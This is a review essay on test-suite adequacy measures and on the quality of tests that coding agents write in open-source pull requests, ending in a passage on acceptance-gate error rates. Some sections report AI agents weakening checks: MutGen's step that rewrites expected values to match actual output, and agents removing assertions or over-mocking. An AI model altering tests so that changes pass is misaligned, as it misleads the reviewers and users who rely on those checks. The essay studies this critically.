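Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, made 31,000 test suites by randomly sampling the existing tests of five large open-source Java programs. For each program, they made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, up to 3,000 tests where the program had that many. They had no real bugs to count, so they measured a suite's effectiveness as the share of mutants it detected. They excluded any mutant that the program's full suite missed, treating it as equivalent to the original program, which removed up to 35% of a program's mutants.

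Across random subsets of different sizes, coverage correlated strongly with the number of mutants detected, with a τ between 0.79 and 0.95 depending on the program and the type of coverage. But larger subsets run more code and detect more mutants simply because they have more tests. Among subsets of the same size, the correlation was lower in every program. For Joda Time, a library for dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to practically nothing. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful.

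They also measured effectiveness as the share of mutants a suite detected among those in the code it ran, which shows how thoroughly the suite checks that code. When suite size was fixed, this measure's correlation with coverage was generally low. For HSQLDB, a database program, the correlation was negative (−0.35) even when size was allowed to vary. Suites with higher coverage of that program included tests that ran a lot of code but detected few of the mutants in it.

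Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is good for finding untested code, but that a fixed coverage target is unlikely to produce an effective test suite. They thought mutation score might work better.

Papadakis and colleagues tested that idea in 2018 on 231 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs and fixes. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, by Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020; not the team that studied agents' own tests on SWE-bench), summarizes their work. For each bug, Papadakis and colleagues pooled developers' tests with generated ones and drew 10,000 suites of fixed sizes and 10,000 of random sizes. Mutation score had a moderate to strong correlation with bug detection when suite size varied, but a negligible to weak one when size was fixed. On this evidence, coverage and mutation score could both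 measure little more than the number of tests, and they take more work to compute.

### The objection to fixing the size

Chen, Holmes and colleagues later argued that the evidence was misleading. Other studies had found the opposite. Gopinath and colleagues (2014) found a strong correlation between statement coverage and mutants detected across 250 Java projects, and taking suite size into account did not improve it. Just and colleagues (2014) found a moderate to strong correlation between mutants detected and real bugs detected, which remained significant after they controlled for coverage.

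Part of the objection is that developers write tests for a feature or a bug, and the number of tests is a by-product. Merging ten small tests into one large one would change it. If developers raise coverage by adding tests, coverage and the number of tests rise together. Holding the number constant then leaves little variation in coverage, which shrinks the correlation with bug detection and removes most of the effect the study is meant to measure.

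The rest is arithmetic. A suite either detects a given bug or does not, and a yes-or-no outcome can't correlate perfectly with a score that varies smoothly. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a share *p* of the suites detects the bug, the highest possible correlation is:

r_max = exp(−z² ÷ 2) ÷ √(2πp(1 − p))

Here *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. The maximum is about 0.80 when half the suites detect the bug, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. At 0.58, the usual scale would describe a perfect relationship as moderate.

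Papadakis and colleagues' data include many such cases. The table shows the correlation between mutation score and bug detection for four of the bugs, first for suites with a fixed share of the pool's tests and then for suites of varying size.

| Bug | Tests in the pool that detect it | 5% of the pool | 10% | 20% | Size varies from 0 to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-24 | 1,998 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
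| Math-6 | 152 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Closure-100 | 23 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Lang-51 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

So many tests detect Chart-24 that practically every suite contains at least one of them, so the correlation is zero however good the mutation score is. For Closure-100, a random tenth of the pool's 6,068 tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 23 that detect the bug, which limits the correlation to at most 0.56. For Lang-51, the correlation is higher when suite size is fixed. If suite size were the cause of the relationship, fixing it should have lowered the correlation for all four bugs.

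I find this objection convincing as a criticism of the method, though it doesn't establish that the measures work.

Chen and colleagues used the same 231 bugs to test whether coverage and mutation help in choosing tests. They picked developers' tests at random and kept a test only if it added coverage or, in another run, only if it detected a new mutant. Both rules produced better suites than random selection of the same number of tests. For suites of equal size, selecting by coverage did at least as well as selecting by mutation until the suite covered everything that the pool of tests could cover. After that, mutants were still useful for choosing tests, and the best method overall was to add tests that increased coverage first, then tests that detected the surviving mutants.

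Researchers also tested what happens when a suite is cut down to fewer tests with the same score. Most suites that kept their full mutation score could still detect the bug, but suites that kept only their full coverage often could not. A team that stops adding tests once it reaches full coverage may therefore stop before its suite can detect the bug.

These results support using both measures to find where a suite needs another test. But developers had written the pool of tests and their expected answers, and the pool already held a test for the bug. An agent that writes new tests to raise a score has to supply the expected answers itself.

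### Tests from eleven models

Zhao and colleagues repeated the 2014 and 2018 studies with tests written by models. They used 318 methods, each with a buggy and a repaired version, from 17 Java projects in Defects4J. Eleven models from six developers wrote tests for both versions. Two ran both with and without a reasoning mode, so there were 13 settings. The models produced 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one test passed on the repaired method and failed on the buggy one.

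The main results concern suites that the models wrote from the repaired code. Zhao and colleagues analysed them in three ways:

- **Within one model.** They drew 100 methods at random, took the model's suite for each, and calculated the average coverage and the share of bugs detected. They repeated this 1,000 times and correlated the two figures.
- **Pooled.** They put the draws from all the models together.
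- **Across models.** They reduced each setting to a single point, with its overall coverage and its overall share of bugs detected, and correlated the 13 points.

The table gives Pearson's r between each measure and bug detection. Raw mutation score includes all of a method's mutants, while normalised mutation score includes only those in code that the suite runs. Modified condition coverage is stricter and is based on combinations of the conditions inside a decision.

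| Measure | Within one model | Pooled | Across models | Across models, 10 tests per suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | mostly below 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Branch coverage | mostly below 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Modified condition coverage | mostly below 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Raw mutation score | weak | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Normalised mutation score | weak | 0.51 | 0.49 (not significant) | 0.53 (not significant) |

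Branch coverage and raw mutation score are good guides to which model writes better regression tests, but this finding rests on only thirteen data points. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.86, and even that treats the two modes of one model as independent. The models, which include GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also well behind current ones.

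The strong and the weak results are compatible. Suppose one model averages 80% branch coverage and detects 40% of the bugs, while a better model averages 90% and detects 55%. Coverage ranks the two models correctly. It may still be almost useless for predicting which of the better model's suites detect their bugs, because that depends on whether a suite happens to use an input that triggers the bug and assert the correct output. The pooled figures fall in between because they mix differences between models with differences between suites from the same model.

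Within one model, high coverage did not even predict a high mutation score. Those correlations, too, were mostly below 0.2.

### Why the 2014 and 2026 findings differ

Zhao and colleagues present their results as a substantial departure from the earlier ones, and they do differ substantially on suite size. The number of tests in a suite barely correlated with its mutation score (0.03 in the pooled data), and fixing it at 10 barely changed the results across models.

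This is mostly because of how the suites were created. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew each suite from a whole project's tests, so a suite of 300 tests covered many more parts of the program than a suite of 3. Zhao and colleagues had one suite per method, usually of around ten tests, and a model often wrote more tests because the method was more complicated. Extra tests of the same method add less than tests of another part of the program.

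The findings on coverage conflict less than they appear to. Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites for the same program, not suites by different authors. The closest comparison in the newer study is between suites from the same model, and those correlations are also weak. The newer study's strong result comes from comparing different models, and it resembles what Gopinath and colleagues found in 2014 when they compared projects. In both the 2014 work and the newer study, coverage was a better guide to which testers were good than to which of a single tester's suites were good.

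The 2014 study also differed in counting only mutants, while the 2026 study counted real bugs too. The developers of the five programs in the 2014 study knew what their code was for, whereas the models in the 2026 study worked mainly from the code itself. This may be why the choice of coverage measure made a difference in 2026, when the correlations between the three types were 0.71 to 0.89, but not in 2014, when they were 0.97 to 0.99.

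### When the code is already wrong

The correlations above are all for tests that a model wrote from correct code. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with tests that the models wrote from the buggy versions, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection in all three views, including the one across models, where the correlation had been strong. Their StringUtils example shows how this can happen. The test ran the faulty line, which counted toward coverage, but it asserted the wrong answer.

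They did not calculate mutation scores for the buggy versions, because mutation testing needs a suite that passes on the unmutated program. A test that exposes the bug fails on the buggy version, so a team would have to remove it before running the tool. The score would then describe only the tests that missed the bug. In the discount example, Suite D, which asserts the right price for an order of 100, can't be scored until someone fixes the function, while Suite C, which asserts the wrong price, scores 100%.

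Coverage predicted bug detection well under two conditions, correct code and a comparison between models. Neither usually holds at a release gate. Teams apply the gate before they know whether a change is correct, and a team that uses one coding agent mostly compares suites from a single model.

The study's figures describe random samples of 100 methods, and it didn't test gates or individual pull requests. Averaging over the samples doesn't explain the weak results within one model, because the averages of random samples have, in expectation, the same correlation as single items. A correlation below 0.2 for samples of 100 methods therefore implies a similar one for single methods. A pull request is a different unit, since it may change several methods and include tests of how they work together.

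Suppose that half of all test suites meet a coverage threshold, half detect the bug, and the correlation between the two is 0.2. Then 60% of the suites that meet the threshold would detect the bug, compared with 40% of those that don't. A team that relied on the threshold would do better than chance, but 40% of the suites it accepted would still miss the bug.

Low coverage is still informative, because no test can detect a fault in a line it never runs. A coverage threshold can therefore justify sending a change back for more tests, but the evidence gives much less reason to release a change because it meets the threshold.

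### Writing tests to kill mutants

If a high mutation score is harder to achieve than high coverage, a team could have the model write tests to raise it. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MutGen, a tool that does this. MutGen runs a mutation tool, shows the model (Llama 3.3 70B) which mutants the tests have missed, prompts it for new tests and repeats the process.

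One example is a function that checks whether a date is valid. For April, it rejects days below 1 and above 30. A mutant also rejects day 1. Models prompted in the ordinary way tended to test day 0 and days from 2 upwards, for which both versions give the same result. Only a test with 1 April detects the mutant. Ordinary prompting reached a mutation score of 53% on this function and stayed there after four rounds, while MutGen reached 100% after two.

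Wang and colleagues compared MutGen with ordinary prompting and with EvoSuite on 204 short Java programs. They had left out programs on which both MutGen and EvoSuite scored 100%.

| Method | Benchmark | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | HumanEval-Java | 93.4% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary prompt | HumanEval-Java | 92.8% | 77.9% |
| MutGen | HumanEval-Java | 95.8% | 89.5% |
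| EvoSuite | LeetCode-Java | 98.9% | 58.9% |
| Ordinary prompt | LeetCode-Java | 92.7% | 69.9% |
| MutGen | LeetCode-Java | 94.8% | 89.1% |

A coverage gate would hardly distinguish the three methods, and on LeetCode-Java the method with the highest coverage had the lowest mutation score. In the most extreme case Wang and colleagues describe, a model's tests for one HumanEval-Java program reached 100% line and branch coverage with a mutation score of 4%. The averages show that this case is not typical.

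It is unknown whether the higher scores mean that the tests find more real bugs. Wang and colleagues assumed that they do, based on earlier research, and did not test it. The weak correlations within one model are a reason for caution, and Zhao and colleagues list the question as still open.

MutGen also has a repair step that would be dangerous at a gate. When a test fails because the program returned an unexpected value, MutGen has the model replace the expected value with the one returned. Similarly, the model changes a failed assertion that something is true into an assertion that it is false. The final suite contains only tests that pass. This is reasonable in the experiment, where the programs are reference solutions, but on an unverified change it would automatically turn Suite D into Suite C.

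### Measuring the assertions

Shi and colleagues propose a measure that concentrates on whether the assertions check anything. Oracle strength starts from the results that a function can produce, meaning the values it returns and the exceptions it throws to signal an error. A tool alters one result at a time, for instance by adding 1 to a returned number or replacing one type of exception with another, and runs the tests:

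oracle strength = altered results that the tests' checks catch ÷ altered results that the tests reach

An ordinary mutation tool also counts a mutant as detected when it makes the program crash, even if the test has no assertion that would have caught the wrong value. Oracle strength excludes these accidental crashes.

Shi and colleagues applied the measure to tests that four models, including GPT-5.4, wrote for 895 complex Java functions. The tests caught 84.2% of altered return values but only 62.5% of altered exceptions. Many tests for exceptions check only that some error occurs, so they pass even when it is the wrong one.

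The tests did worst on functions that build and return an object with several fields, such as a customer record. When the tool replaced the values used to build the object with defaults, the tests caught only 53 of 163 alterations, or 32.5%. When it replaced an object with null, they caught more than 80%. The models' tests usually checked that an object was returned but much less often checked its contents, as in Google's buffer example. A reviewer could look for this pattern without special tools.

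Oracle strength would reveal the weakness of Suite A, which runs the discount function and asserts nothing, but not that of Suite C. Suite C asserts that an order of 100 costs 100, and this assertion gets full credit because it fails when the function returns 101. Shi and colleagues also did not check whether suites with higher oracle strength detect more real bugs.

The formula also leaves out results that the tests never reach, so a suite can score well without testing the difficult cases. The models' tests missed many of these. Where a function had a parameter that could be null, the tests supplied null 34.8% of the time, and they supplied a negative number in 23.8% of the cases that called for one. Shi and colleagues also deleted the contents of "catch" blocks, the code that runs when something goes wrong, and the tests detected the deletion in only 10% of cases. A team that used oracle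 strength in a gate would need a separate check that the tests reach the error handling.

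## Tests that coding agents submit to open-source projects

In the experiments described so far, researchers asked models to write tests, mostly for short programs. An agent working on a real project usually decides for itself whether a change needs tests and what they should check. These decisions are visible in the public pull requests of open-source projects, which several research teams have analysed since early 2026.

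### The AIDev dataset

Most of the teams used AIDev, a collection of about 933,000 GitHub pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Several used a subset, AIDev-pop, which covers only repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). The subset has 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories, and its agents were active between December 2024 and July 2025.

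According to monthly counts in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026), Codex opened 65% of these pull requests, and all of Codex's date from May to July 2025. Claude Code opened only about 460. An average over the whole subset therefore mostly reflects Codex's work in those three months.

AIDev also includes only the agent work that its rules can detect. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) explains that the dataset identifies most agents by the prefix of the branch name, and Claude Code by a line in the pull request's description. If a developer has an agent write a change and then submits it from an ordinary branch, AIDev misses it. The pull requests it does include may contain later commits by people.

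### How often agents include tests

Haque and colleagues counted a pull request as including tests if it adds or changes at least one file whose name or folder marks it as a test. The share of pull requests with tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. However, the January figure covers only Devin, because the subset has no pull requests by the other agents for that month. The share of Devin's pull requests with tests barely changed, and most of the later rise came from Codex.

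| Agent | Pull requests, May to July 2025 | With tests, May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 31% | 39% | 58% |
| Copilot | 4,969 | 35% | 42% | 44% |
| Devin | 2,303 | 31% | 29% | 34% |
| Cursor | 1,539 | 14% | 29% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 407 | 43% | 49% | 55% |

Codex's testing also varied with the kind of work. It included tests in 55% of the pull requests that added a feature, 36% of those that fixed a bug and 8% of those that changed documentation.

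Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, also used AIDev but left out pull requests that change only comments or documentation. Of the 4,387 Java and Python pull requests that change code under test, meaning the program itself and not its tests, 2,176 (49.6%) also change tests. The other half are not all trivial. Among the Python pull requests without tests, 40.5% added a feature and 30.3% fixed a bug. (In Java, the largest group, at 37.6%, carried a documentation label, although these pull requests also touched code.)

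Project maintainers did not insist on tests. They merged 77% of the pull requests that changed code without changing tests, and 62% of those that changed both. The lower rate may be due to size rather than the tests themselves, because pull requests with tests are usually much larger. Among Copilot's pull requests, Haque and colleagues found a median of 323 changed lines in those with tests and 49 in those without.

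The median Codex pull request with tests closed less than a minute after it opened, and maintainers merged 85% of the closed ones. Whoever ran the agent may have read the change beforehand, but nobody else could have checked the quality of its tests in that time.

### Whether the tests run the changed lines

An agent can add a test file unrelated to the code it changed, so Dipongkor and colleagues ran the tests to check for this. They took merged pull requests from repositories that had at least ten by agents. They could build and measure 10 of 14 Java repositories and 34 of 55 Python ones, which left 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests.

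For each pull request, the researchers ran the project's whole test suite and recorded which of the added executable lines it reached. If the agent had also changed tests, they undid only the test changes and ran the suite again. The difference between the two runs is the changed-line coverage that the agent's tests contributed.

Without the agents' tests, the existing test suites ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. A release gate that requires only that existing tests pass can approve such a pull request without running any of the changed code.

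The next table covers the pull requests in which the agent changed both code and tests.

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 64 | 605 |
| Changed-line coverage without the agent's tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Changed-line coverage with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Average gain, in percentage points | 15.6 | 9.6 |
| Pull requests with any gain | 23 (35.9%) | 136 (22.5%) |
| Average gain for new features | 47.3 (17 pull requests) | 13.0 (364) |
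| Average gain for bug fixes | 5.0 (29) | 6.6 (141) |

On average, the Java pull requests would clear Chromium's default threshold of 70%, and the Python ones would fall far short.

Dipongkor and colleagues report that existing tests already ran every changed line in 42.2% of the Java pull requests, so new tests could not have raised coverage there. That percentage matches 27 of the 64. If that is what it refers to, agents' tests raised coverage in 23 of the 37 Java pull requests where they could have done so, or 62%, well above the headline figure of 35.9%.

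Of the Python pull requests that did not increase coverage, only 8% were already fully covered. In 74.8%, the agent had added tests that did not run the lines it had changed. Dipongkor and colleagues say they do not yet know why.

Their data suggest that part of the problem lies outside the tests themselves. Python normally runs a file's import statements and function definitions as soon as it loads the file. Yet 58.4% of the import lines and 54.1% of the definitions that agents added never ran, so the tests probably never loaded many of these files. The projects may have had no tests for them, or some tests may have failed to start on the researchers' machines, for example because they needed a database or a password. If tests failed to start, they cover more code than the Python figures show.

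#### Error handling

The tests missed error handling most often. In Java, they failed to run 37 of the 43 lines (86.0%) that agents added in try-catch blocks, which attempt an operation and respond if it fails, and 54 of the 80 added lines (67.5%) that throw an error. These counts are small, but the gap from ordinary code is large. The tests missed only 16.1% of the added assignments, which are lines that store a value.

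Python has plenty of data, but the gap between error handling and other code is smaller. The tests missed 81.0% of 1,356 lines in "except" blocks and 82.3% of 536 lines that raise an error, but they also missed 63.1% of assignments. Neither language's results are conclusive alone. Together they are consistent with the experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which models' tests rarely failed when someone emptied a "catch" block, and they give reviewers a good reason to look at error handling first.

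The sample is also limited to merged pull requests, and the Java repositories that the researchers could build had a median of 29,000 lines, compared with 102,000 for all the Java projects.

#### Coverage of the whole project

Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) were more favourable in *Testing with AI Agents*, where they concluded that agents improve coverage at least as much as people do. From the AIDev projects that use TypeScript and the test tool vitest, they selected the ten with the most test additions by agents. They could measure coverage automatically in three of these, and compared each project's coverage before and after commits (saved sets of changes), 59 by agents and 472 by people.

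After an agent's commit, statement coverage rose only slightly, by an average of 0.072 percentage points in one project and 0.030 in another, and did not change in the third. In a program of 50,000 statements, a rise of 0.072 points means that the tests run 36 more statements.

This is consistent with the Python and Java results, because Yoshimoto and colleagues measured coverage of the whole program, which a single commit can hardly change. The program's code may also change between the two measurements, so a rise in coverage does not show that an agent's tests ran the agent's own changes. A gate on individual pull requests depends on whether the tests run the changed code, which only the study by Dipongkor and colleagues isolates.

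### Whether the tests check anything

A test that runs the changed lines still needs an oracle. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) searched for oracles in 86,156 patches from AIDev-pop, where a patch is everything that one pull request changed in one test file. They checked the added lines for the assertion commands of common testing tools and sorted the patches into eight categories. The table illustrates the categories with the shop's discount function from the first section.

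| Category | Rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No assertion | Weak | Run the function on an order of 150 |
| Existence only | Weak | The result is not null |
| True or false only, with no value compared | Weak | "Has a discount" is true |
| Mock calls only | Weak | The code called the stand-in for the payment service |
| Snapshot only | Weak | The printed receipt matches a saved copy |
| Value | Strong | An order of 150 costs 135 |
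| Error, contents or type | Strong | A negative order causes an error |
| Two or more kinds of strong check | Strong | Both of the above |

Banik and colleagues rated 80.2% of the patches weak. Their program's labels matched those of human readers on 86.7% of a sample of 384 patches. Counting mock calls and snapshots as strong would change the share rated weak by less than one percentage point.

The 80.2% nevertheless overstates the problem, because a patch to an existing file shows only what changed. Suppose the shop's test file lists orders with their correct prices, and one assertion checks every pair in the list. If an agent adds the pair "100, 90", the test exposes the bug in the function, but the search would label the patch "no assertion" because the added line doesn't contain one.

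Banik and colleagues recognise this problem and report new files separately, since a patch that creates a file contains all of it. The share of new files with a strong oracle ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. These figures are more reliable, although a new file in a test folder may hold only shared set-up code, and a test may call a function in another file to make its assertion. The agents differ too much for a single percentage to describe "agent-written tests". Codex also strongly affects any overall figure because it wrote most of the pull requests.

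Strong oracles appeared in 25.6% of bug-fix patches but only 18.2% of feature patches. New features need them most, because there is no earlier version to check the new behavior against.

#### A much lower estimate

Milanese and colleagues found a very different figure for Java. Only 6.4% of the tests added in pull requests with agent involvement had no oracle, compared with 10.6% in pull requests without detectable agent involvement.

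The two studies counted different things. Milanese and colleagues examined complete new tests and accepted any assertion, including a check that a result is not null. They also accepted checks on mock calls. Banik and colleagues examined patches and rated both kinds of check as weak. It is quite possible that most agent-written tests contain an assertion but that many of those assertions are too weak to catch a wrong value.

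In the TypeScript projects, Yoshimoto and colleagues found a median of two assertions in agents' tests and one in people's. This does not show that the agents' tests are better, because two checks that an object exists are less useful than one check that its price is correct.

A test suite rated strong can still contain a wrong expected value. Suite C, for example, would be rated strong despite its wrong price. Banik and colleagues make the same point about their value category. None of these repository studies compares the assertions with a specification.

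#### Mocks

An agent can also weaken a test by replacing too much of the program with mocks. Suppose the shop's checkout sends each payment to a bank. A test shouldn't move real money, so it uses a mock that always answers "accepted". If the bank expects the amount in cents and the shop sends it in euros, the test passes even though the real payment is wrong. The test can catch this error only if the mock handles amounts as the bank does, but the same agent may have written both the checkout code and the mock while misunderstanding what the bank expects.

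*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) compares how often agents and people add mocks. It covers more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories that contain configuration files for coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agents' commits added a mock, compared with 26% of the others.

The study detected mocks by looking for new names that contain words such as "mock", "stub", "spy" or "fake". A manual check of 100 of the commits found mocks in 94. The method cannot show whether a mock was appropriate, and a commit with more test code has more chances to include one. The result supports a suspicion that mocks are overused, but a team would have to read the tests to confirm it.

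### How agents' tests compare with people's

People also leave code untested, so a poor result from a study of agents alone does not show that they are worse than people. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) compared Python test files from agents' and people's pull requests in the AIDev dataset. They searched the text of the files for features associated with good or bad tests, but did not run the tests.

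Agents' test files covered more kinds of edge cases, the unusual inputs that often expose bugs. The researchers counted how many kinds of edge-case value each file passes to the code: null, zero, minus one, an empty text or an empty collection. A random sample of agents' files averaged 0.62 kinds, and people's files averaged 0.32. Zero appeared in 27.7% of the agents' files and 11.2% of the people's.

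A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others. Test files written by agents averaged 0.41 patterns that can signal flakiness, compared with 0.30 for files written by people. The patterns include random numbers, fixed waiting times, file access and reading the clock. Many tests that open a file are reliable, so these averages are not rates of flaky tests. Jhanglani and colleagues planned to run 1,000 suspect tests from each group 100 times to see which were flaky, but they report no results from those runs.

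Both differences might simply mean that agents write longer files, since a longer file has more room for edge cases and for suspicious patterns. The search had other problems as well:

- It did not recognise the plain "assert" statement of pytest, Python's most popular testing tool. It found assertions in only 1,730 of the 24,941 human files, and Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates their comparison of assertion strength.
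- It found no negative numbers in either group, which they describe as a blind spot of both agents and people. The blind spot is more likely in the search. Python's parser treats −1 as a minus sign applied to the number 1, so a rule that looks for the constant −1 never finds it.

The edge-case result is still plausible. It is compatible with Shi and colleagues' finding that models' tests often leave out null, because people could leave out such inputs even more often than agents do.

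#### Differences between projects

Comparisons that put all projects together have a more general weakness, because differences between projects can look like differences between agents and people. For example, one project might be strict about tests and receive most of its pull requests from people, while another is lax and receives most of them from agents.

| Pull requests with tests | Strict project | Lax project | Together |
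|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 720 of 900 (80%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |
| By agents | 85 of 100 (85%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 445 of 1,000 (44.5%) |

Agents include tests more often than people do in each of the two projects, but much less often when the projects are combined. This is mostly because a larger share of the agents' work than of people's is in the project where tests are less common.

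Milanese and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. They collected 114,134 merged pull requests, dated January 2025 to April 2026, from 391 Java repositories that each had at least ten pull requests with traces of a coding agent and ten without. Across all the repositories, 60.1% of the pull requests with agent involvement changed test code, compared with 59.4% of the others. When they compared pull requests of the same size within the same repository, the estimates for a typical repository were 55.0% with agent involvement and 45.8% without. This difference nearly disappeared in the combined figures because the agents had worked mostly in projects that test less.

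Some results changed direction when agents and people were compared within repositories. In pull requests that changed both program code and tests, agents devoted slightly less of the change to tests than people did in the combined data (51.7% of changed lines, against 52.7%), but about six percentage points more within repositories. Results also varied between projects. Without adjustment for size, agents' pull requests changed tests more often than people's in 272 repositories and less often in 114.

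The comparisons of mocks and edge cases combine many projects, so they could have the same flaw. When Milanese and colleagues compared new tests within Java repositories, they detected no difference in how often the tests create mocks. Differences between projects may therefore explain some of the gap that Hora and Robbes found, although the Java estimate is imprecise and the two studies cover different languages.

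#### Writing tests and maintaining them

Within repositories, pull requests with agent involvement differed most clearly from people's in how they treated existing tests. For every 100 pull requests, 5 to 8 fewer modified existing tests and 1 to 4 fewer deleted them, while about 7 to 10 more added new tests. The new tests were similar to people's in length, number of assertions and the amount of code they target.

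(This may seem to contradict Dipongkor and colleagues, who found agents deleting 82 tests and adding 31. Those numbers come from a small group of Java pull requests that had not improved coverage, so they do not describe agents' work in general.)

If a test isn't updated when a requirement changes, it may still pass without checking the new behaviour, so a deployment gate that relies on passing tests can let untested behaviour through. Milanese and colleagues mention a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on outdated tests that still passed. Agents react to failures, so a passing test doesn't prompt them to update it.

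An agent could also remove the assertion from a test that blocks its change. Agents' pull requests removed the oracle entirely from 0.79% of the tests they modified, compared with 0.49% for people's. Some of these assertions may only have moved to another function. Most of the removals were in a few projects, and in seven of them agents were clearly more likely than people to remove the oracle. The data include only merged changes, so they leave out attempts that a reviewer rejected. They also don't show how often an agent kept the assertion but changed its expected value to a wrong one, which is what turned Suite D into Suite C.

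#### Why the findings sound so different

Milanese and colleagues also ran the tests in 95 of the repositories. For pull requests that changed both code and tests, the full suite ran an estimated 51.3% of the new program lines when an agent was involved and 48.1% when none was. The data are compatible with coverage being anywhere from about 3 percentage points lower to about 9 points higher with agents.

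Coverage differed significantly only in pull requests that changed nothing but tests. In those, agents' tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes they touched, and people's tests ran 55.6%. (A class is a unit of Java code that groups related functions.) Only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups, so this result needs confirmation.

The coverage estimates explain much of the disagreement between the favourable and unfavourable studies. Dipongkor et al. and Banik et al. examined only agents and found many untested lines and weak assertions. Milanese et al. compared agents with people and found them similar. Both findings can be right, because agents and people each left about half of their new lines untested.

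Which finding matters depends on how a team uses the tests. It is reassuring that an agent's tests are about as thorough as a colleague's if people still review every change, but the comparison helps very little if passing the tests is supposed to replace that review. Teams have never had to rely on a colleague's tests alone, since the colleague usually understood the change and somebody else read it.

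The Java coverage figures also vary widely with the choice of projects. With the agents' tests included, Dipongkor and colleagues measured 86.1% coverage of changed lines across 64 pull requests from at most ten repositories. Milanese and colleagues estimated the corresponding figure at 51.3% for a typical repository among 95.

Among these repository studies, only *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) measures whether the tests detect faults. It compares the share of mutants that Claude's and people's tests detect in two Python projects: Quay, which stores packaged software, and AWX, a web interface for automating computer administration. It concludes that Claude's tests are not weaker than people's.

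This is the most direct evidence in the agents' favour, but it covers only one agent and two projects. In both projects, the commits with AI-written tests almost always also contained the new feature, and a mutation score cannot show whether the tests repeat that feature's mistakes. A Quay maintainer said that Claude Code had worked largely on its own from a ticket number. The AWX developers did not reply, so nobody outside that project knows how much people edited its tests.

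### How far the older data apply to current agents

AIDev-pop ends in July 2025, and coding agents have changed a lot since then. Even within the dataset, the share of Codex pull requests with tests rose from 31% to 58% in two months. A team therefore can't assume that half of its agent's changes will arrive without tests, or that Claude Code and Codex still differ in their use of strong oracles as they did then.

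The Java data of Milanese and colleagues are more recent. They run to April 2026, and 40% of the pull requests with agent involvement date from the last two months. The milder results may reflect better agents, but the projects also differ. The median repository in their data has 3 stars, whereas AIDev-pop requires more than 100. None of these studies applies the same measurement to the same projects in both periods, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from better agents.

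Some of these weaknesses may persist even as the percentages change. Errors such as a lost connection are hard to reproduce in a test, whether a person or an agent writes it. An agent that works by fixing failures can also easily overlook outdated tests that still pass. A more capable agent could handle both, but it would have to look for problems that do not appear in the test results.

A team's own pull requests are better evidence for that team than any of these averages. In the Java data, the structure of new tests varied more between projects than between agents and people. Dipongkor and colleagues' method, which runs the suite with and without the agent's tests, works equally well in private and public repositories.

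## How often acceptance tests pass wrong code or reject correct code

Coding benchmarks accept or reject an agent's change by running tests, as a release gate does, and auditors can then check whether those decisions were correct. This makes benchmarks better evidence than the histories of open-source projects, which show what tests agents write but seldom whether a change that passed its tests was correct.

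Acceptance tests can produce false acceptances, where a wrong change passes, and false rejections, where a correct change fails.

false acceptance rate = wrong changes that pass ÷ all wrong changes

false rejection rate = correct changes that fail ÷ all correct changes

A team that deploys every change that passes also wants to know what share of accepted changes are wrong. That share depends on how often the tests pass wrong code, how often they reject correct code, and how often the agent writes wrong code.

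### From error rates to wrong releases

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of an agent's changes are wrong and that the gate passes 95% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 changes, 800 are correct, and 760 of those pass. The table shows what happens to the 200 wrong changes at three assumed catch rates (100% minus the false acceptance rate). The first two are the rates at which tests written with and without sight of the faulty code detected faults in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues. The third is a hypothetical rate for a much better test suite.

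| Wrong changes caught | Wrong changes accepted | All changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that are wrong | Correct changes among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 172 | 932 | 18.5% | 40 of 68 |
| 25% | 150 | 910 | 16.5% | 40 of 90 |
| 80% | 40 | 800 | 5.0% | 40 of 200 |

In general:

share of accepted changes that are wrong = w(1 − c) ÷ [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)p]

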